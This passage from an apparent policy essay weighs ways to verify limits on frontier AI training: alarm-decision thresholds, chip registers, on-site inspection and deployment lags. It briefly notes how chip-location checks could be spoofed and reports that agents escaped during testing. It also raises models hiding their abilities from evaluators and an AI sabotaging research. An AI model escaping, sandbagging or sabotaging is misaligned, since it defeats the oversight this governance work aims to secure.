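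The second check also has to be wrong for different reasons than the first. Scientific computing with a regular cycle can produce a power draw that resembles training, and a second power meter would probably give the same false alarm. If half of the false alarms had a cause that triggered both checks, an alarm supported by both would be correct 75% of the time instead of 97%. Interviews with staff or a re-run of the declared work would be better second checks because neither depends on the rhythm of the power draw. Repeating the power test the next day would remove false alarms due to chance but not those from a scientific job that ran all week.

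### How sure the verifier has to be

Whether 64% is enough depends on what the verifier plans to do and what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability of a real breach, F the cost of acting against an innocent operator, and M the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that acting would have prevented. If the verifier acts, its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. If it does nothing, the expected loss is p × M. Acting is therefore the better choice when:

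p > F ÷ (F + M)

The next table applies this rule to four actions. The costs of a pause and of an abandoned run come from the earlier example of 100,000 chips, and the other figures are invented.

| Action | Cost if the operator is innocent | Act above this probability if a miss costs $100 million | Act above this probability if a miss costs $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | $20,000 | 0.02% | 0.0002% |
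| Visit the site | $2 million | 2% | 0.02% |
| Pause the run for a week | $34 million | 25% | 0.3% |
| Make the operator abandon a finished run | $139 million | 58% | 1.4% |

A question or a visit costs an innocent operator much less than a halt, so it is justified at a much lower probability that the alarm is right. If a miss costs $100 million, a day-long alarm with a 12% chance of being right justifies a visit but not a pause. A 64% chance justifies a pause, and is just enough to justify the verifier making the operator abandon the run.

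If a miss costs $10 billion, the verifier following the same rule would pause a run on evidence that is almost certainly wrong. Some people would accept this, since a dangerous model might do far more than $10 billion in harm. But a week's pause after each of 180 false alarms a year would cost about $6 billion if every site had 100,000 chips, and operators or whole states might leave the agreement. F should include some of that damage, which raises the probability needed for a halt.

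The rule also treats the decision as a single choice, but the verifier can often ask questions first and halt the run later. In a 29-day run, the verifier could respond to an alarm on day 1 with questions and a visit, decide on day 9, and still have 20 days left. Shorter runs force the verifier to act on weaker evidence. A three-day run would end before the inspection did, so the verifier would have to choose between pausing it at 64% and letting it finish.

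Acting earlier is not always easier to justify. Suppose a year's delay to the imagined site costs 10% of its $4.5 billion value, or $450 million. Even if missing a violation costs $10 billion, the verifier should stop construction only if the probability of a violation is above 4.3%. When the verifier knows only that someone is building a data centre, that probability is 0.2%, which is too low to justify stopping construction but easily enough to justify asking who will use the site.

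If the verifier waits too long, M falls because there is less harm left to prevent. If the operator has probably copied the model already, a pause might avert only half of a $100 million loss. The probability needed to justify a week's pause then rises from 25% to 40%. Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if the verifier's confidence rises faster than that required probability.

### The case for tracking chips

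Scher and Thiergart would start by tracking AI chips from the factory, which they argue is more reliable than hoping to discover secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, so inspectors can watch the supply chain, whereas a hidden building may be difficult to find. Developers may also learn to train one model across many ordinary sites, leaving no single large building to look for.

Under Scher and Thiergart's plan, inspectors use a chip register to learn where the chips are, then check that nobody is using them for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to have trouble distinguishing training from other work using outside measurements such as power draw when a state is trying to deceive them. The register limits how much that matters, because a state without enough unregistered chips has to cheat at a site that inspectors already know.

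Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras almost immediately if states let them in. New chips could also help prove their location by answering messages from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres from the server. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could use another device near the server to reply in its place.

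Tracking chips has the advantage of not depending on anyone's ability to judge a model. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work says that AI abilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. A chip register would be just as accurate even if a model hid its abilities.

But even a small gap in the register could leave out enough chips for a dangerous project. If it covered 99% of ten million chips, the missing 100,000 would be enough for the 29-day run. If algorithms improve threefold a year, then two years later about 11,000 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time. Supporters can reply that this is a reason to start now, since a chip is much easier to register when it leaves the factory than after several resales.

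### The case for monitoring runs

People who prefer to monitor the training run itself argue that chips have too many legitimate uses for possessing them to indicate much. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work alongside staff at laboratories and data centres, with access to digital information, hardware and research projects. It concludes that hiding unapproved training from them would be extremely hard, like taking off in a plane without air-traffic control noticing.

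That is plausible at a site with permanent inspectors. But a secret training run can happen wherever there are enough chips that the inspectors don't know about, whereas an aircraft needs a runway. Monitoring training runs therefore depends on a fairly complete chip register, and Scher and Thiergart themselves recommend watching both chips and data centres.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a temporary pause in which AI companies may use their chips only to serve outside customers. This would make inspectors' work much simpler, because any frontier training would break the rule, and nobody would have to measure its size or predict what the model could do. Companies could still prepare training data for later use and keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until the government has rules that allow training to resume.

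For longer-term use, the group suggests that at least 70% of a company's computing should serve outside customers and 25% should go to safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Auditors then wouldn't have to decide whether a project was really about safety, because a company that used this share to make its models more capable would be giving the results to its competitors.

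The strongest argument for acting during a run is that the operator does not yet have the finished model. The strongest objection is that many of the runs the verifier stops may be harmless, because it does not know what the finished model will be able to do. One response is to use signals from a run mainly to decide where to send inspectors. The decision rule supports this because a visit requires far less certainty than a halt.

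### The case for waiting until training ends

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argues for slower AI development, but states that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his proposal, companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

He saw little use for a slowdown in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn a lot about those dangers from current models, and that an extra year or two to study these models could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a company needs the finished model to make good use of the delay.

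His plan also includes checks during training. The September essay calls for evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, who would examine training processes as well as completed models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements, including risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. According to a summary in the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026), companies would have to assess the risks each time they started to train a frontier model or use one internally. The government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases. Models that became more capable without matching gains in safety could also be barred from training or deployment.

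The speed limit is the part that clearly applies after training. Parekh reports that since November 2026, Anthropic has had a rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Safety and security work can begin at once. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the 14-day wait as a sign of the competitive pressure on the company.

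Others call this kind of rule a deployment lag, and their versions differ in length and in what they forbid:

| Proposal | Wait | What the company may not do in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's current practice | 14 days after training | Use the model to make future models more capable |
| Amodei's proposal for a law | 60 to 90 days | Use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one |
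| AI Futures Project | Perhaps nine months after training | Use the model for AI research and development |
| annawang | 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90, after filing a checkpoint's hash | Use that checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing |

At the imagined site, training ends in month 26 and staff start using the model for research in month 27. A 14-day wait would change nothing, because the operator already spends a month on tests. A 90-day wait would delay research use until month 29, so the test results would give two months' warning. A nine-month wait would delay it until month 35, four months after the public got the model. In nuclear terms, the two longer waits would lengthen the conversion time without speeding up the inspectors' work.

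The AI Futures Project considers this reversed order an advantage, because society would see a model before it helped to build its successor. The lag would also delay the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or shape the next model to its own ends. The lag would slow the company more if progress were faster. Researchers lose little by using a nine-month-old model if models improve little in that time, but they lose a great deal if AI research accelerates sharply, because the old model is then much weaker than the new one. People who doubt such an acceleration might therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to slow companies very little.

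The last version in the table, from annawang's LessWrong post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), applies to checkpoints from any phase of training. The waiting period starts on the day the company sends an auditor a checkpoint's hash, and training can continue during it. If the imagined site's operator sent the hash of a checkpoint after six of the eight weeks of RL and the wait was 14 days, its staff could use that checkpoint on the day RL ended, but would have to wait another two weeks to use the final one. annawang decided against blocking further training because companies would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and because unused improvements in algorithms would build up during the delay.

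An auditor would need to know which model the staff were using and for what. The records that Dean and Larsen propose would help, since each internal request would list the model and any research jobs it launched. An auditor could search these records for jobs in which the model was too new, but would still have to decide what counts as research and check whether a new model was writing training data for an older one. A model under constant revision also has no obvious last day of training, which is a good reason to count the delay from the day the company files a hash.

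An alternative to lags is to cap how much computing a company may use to make models more capable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge such caps to be about as good as lags or slightly better. A cap slows a company immediately, while a lag has more effect later. Ideally, elifland and romeo would combine the two, but they think the options are close enough that political feasibility should decide between them.

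A lag suits a verifier because a mistake does little damage. The chips can keep serving customers, and nobody throws away a training run. The evidence is also better, because testers can examine the finished model. But the model already exists, so someone could steal it, or it could escape. The agents in the July attack on Hugging Face, which Amodei gives as one of his main reasons for wanting a slower pace, escaped while OpenAI was testing them. All the lags in the table allow testing from the first day, so a similar escape could happen during any of them. Evaluators who examined the training process might have found the problem earlier, which supports the part of his plan that does not depend on a lag.

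People also disagree about who should set the length of the wait. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Amodei is asking for a law, which partly answers this objection. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also calls for government powers to prevent or discourage companies from deploying models that carry a serious risk of catastrophe. But Anthropic chose the current 14-day wait itself and can change it.
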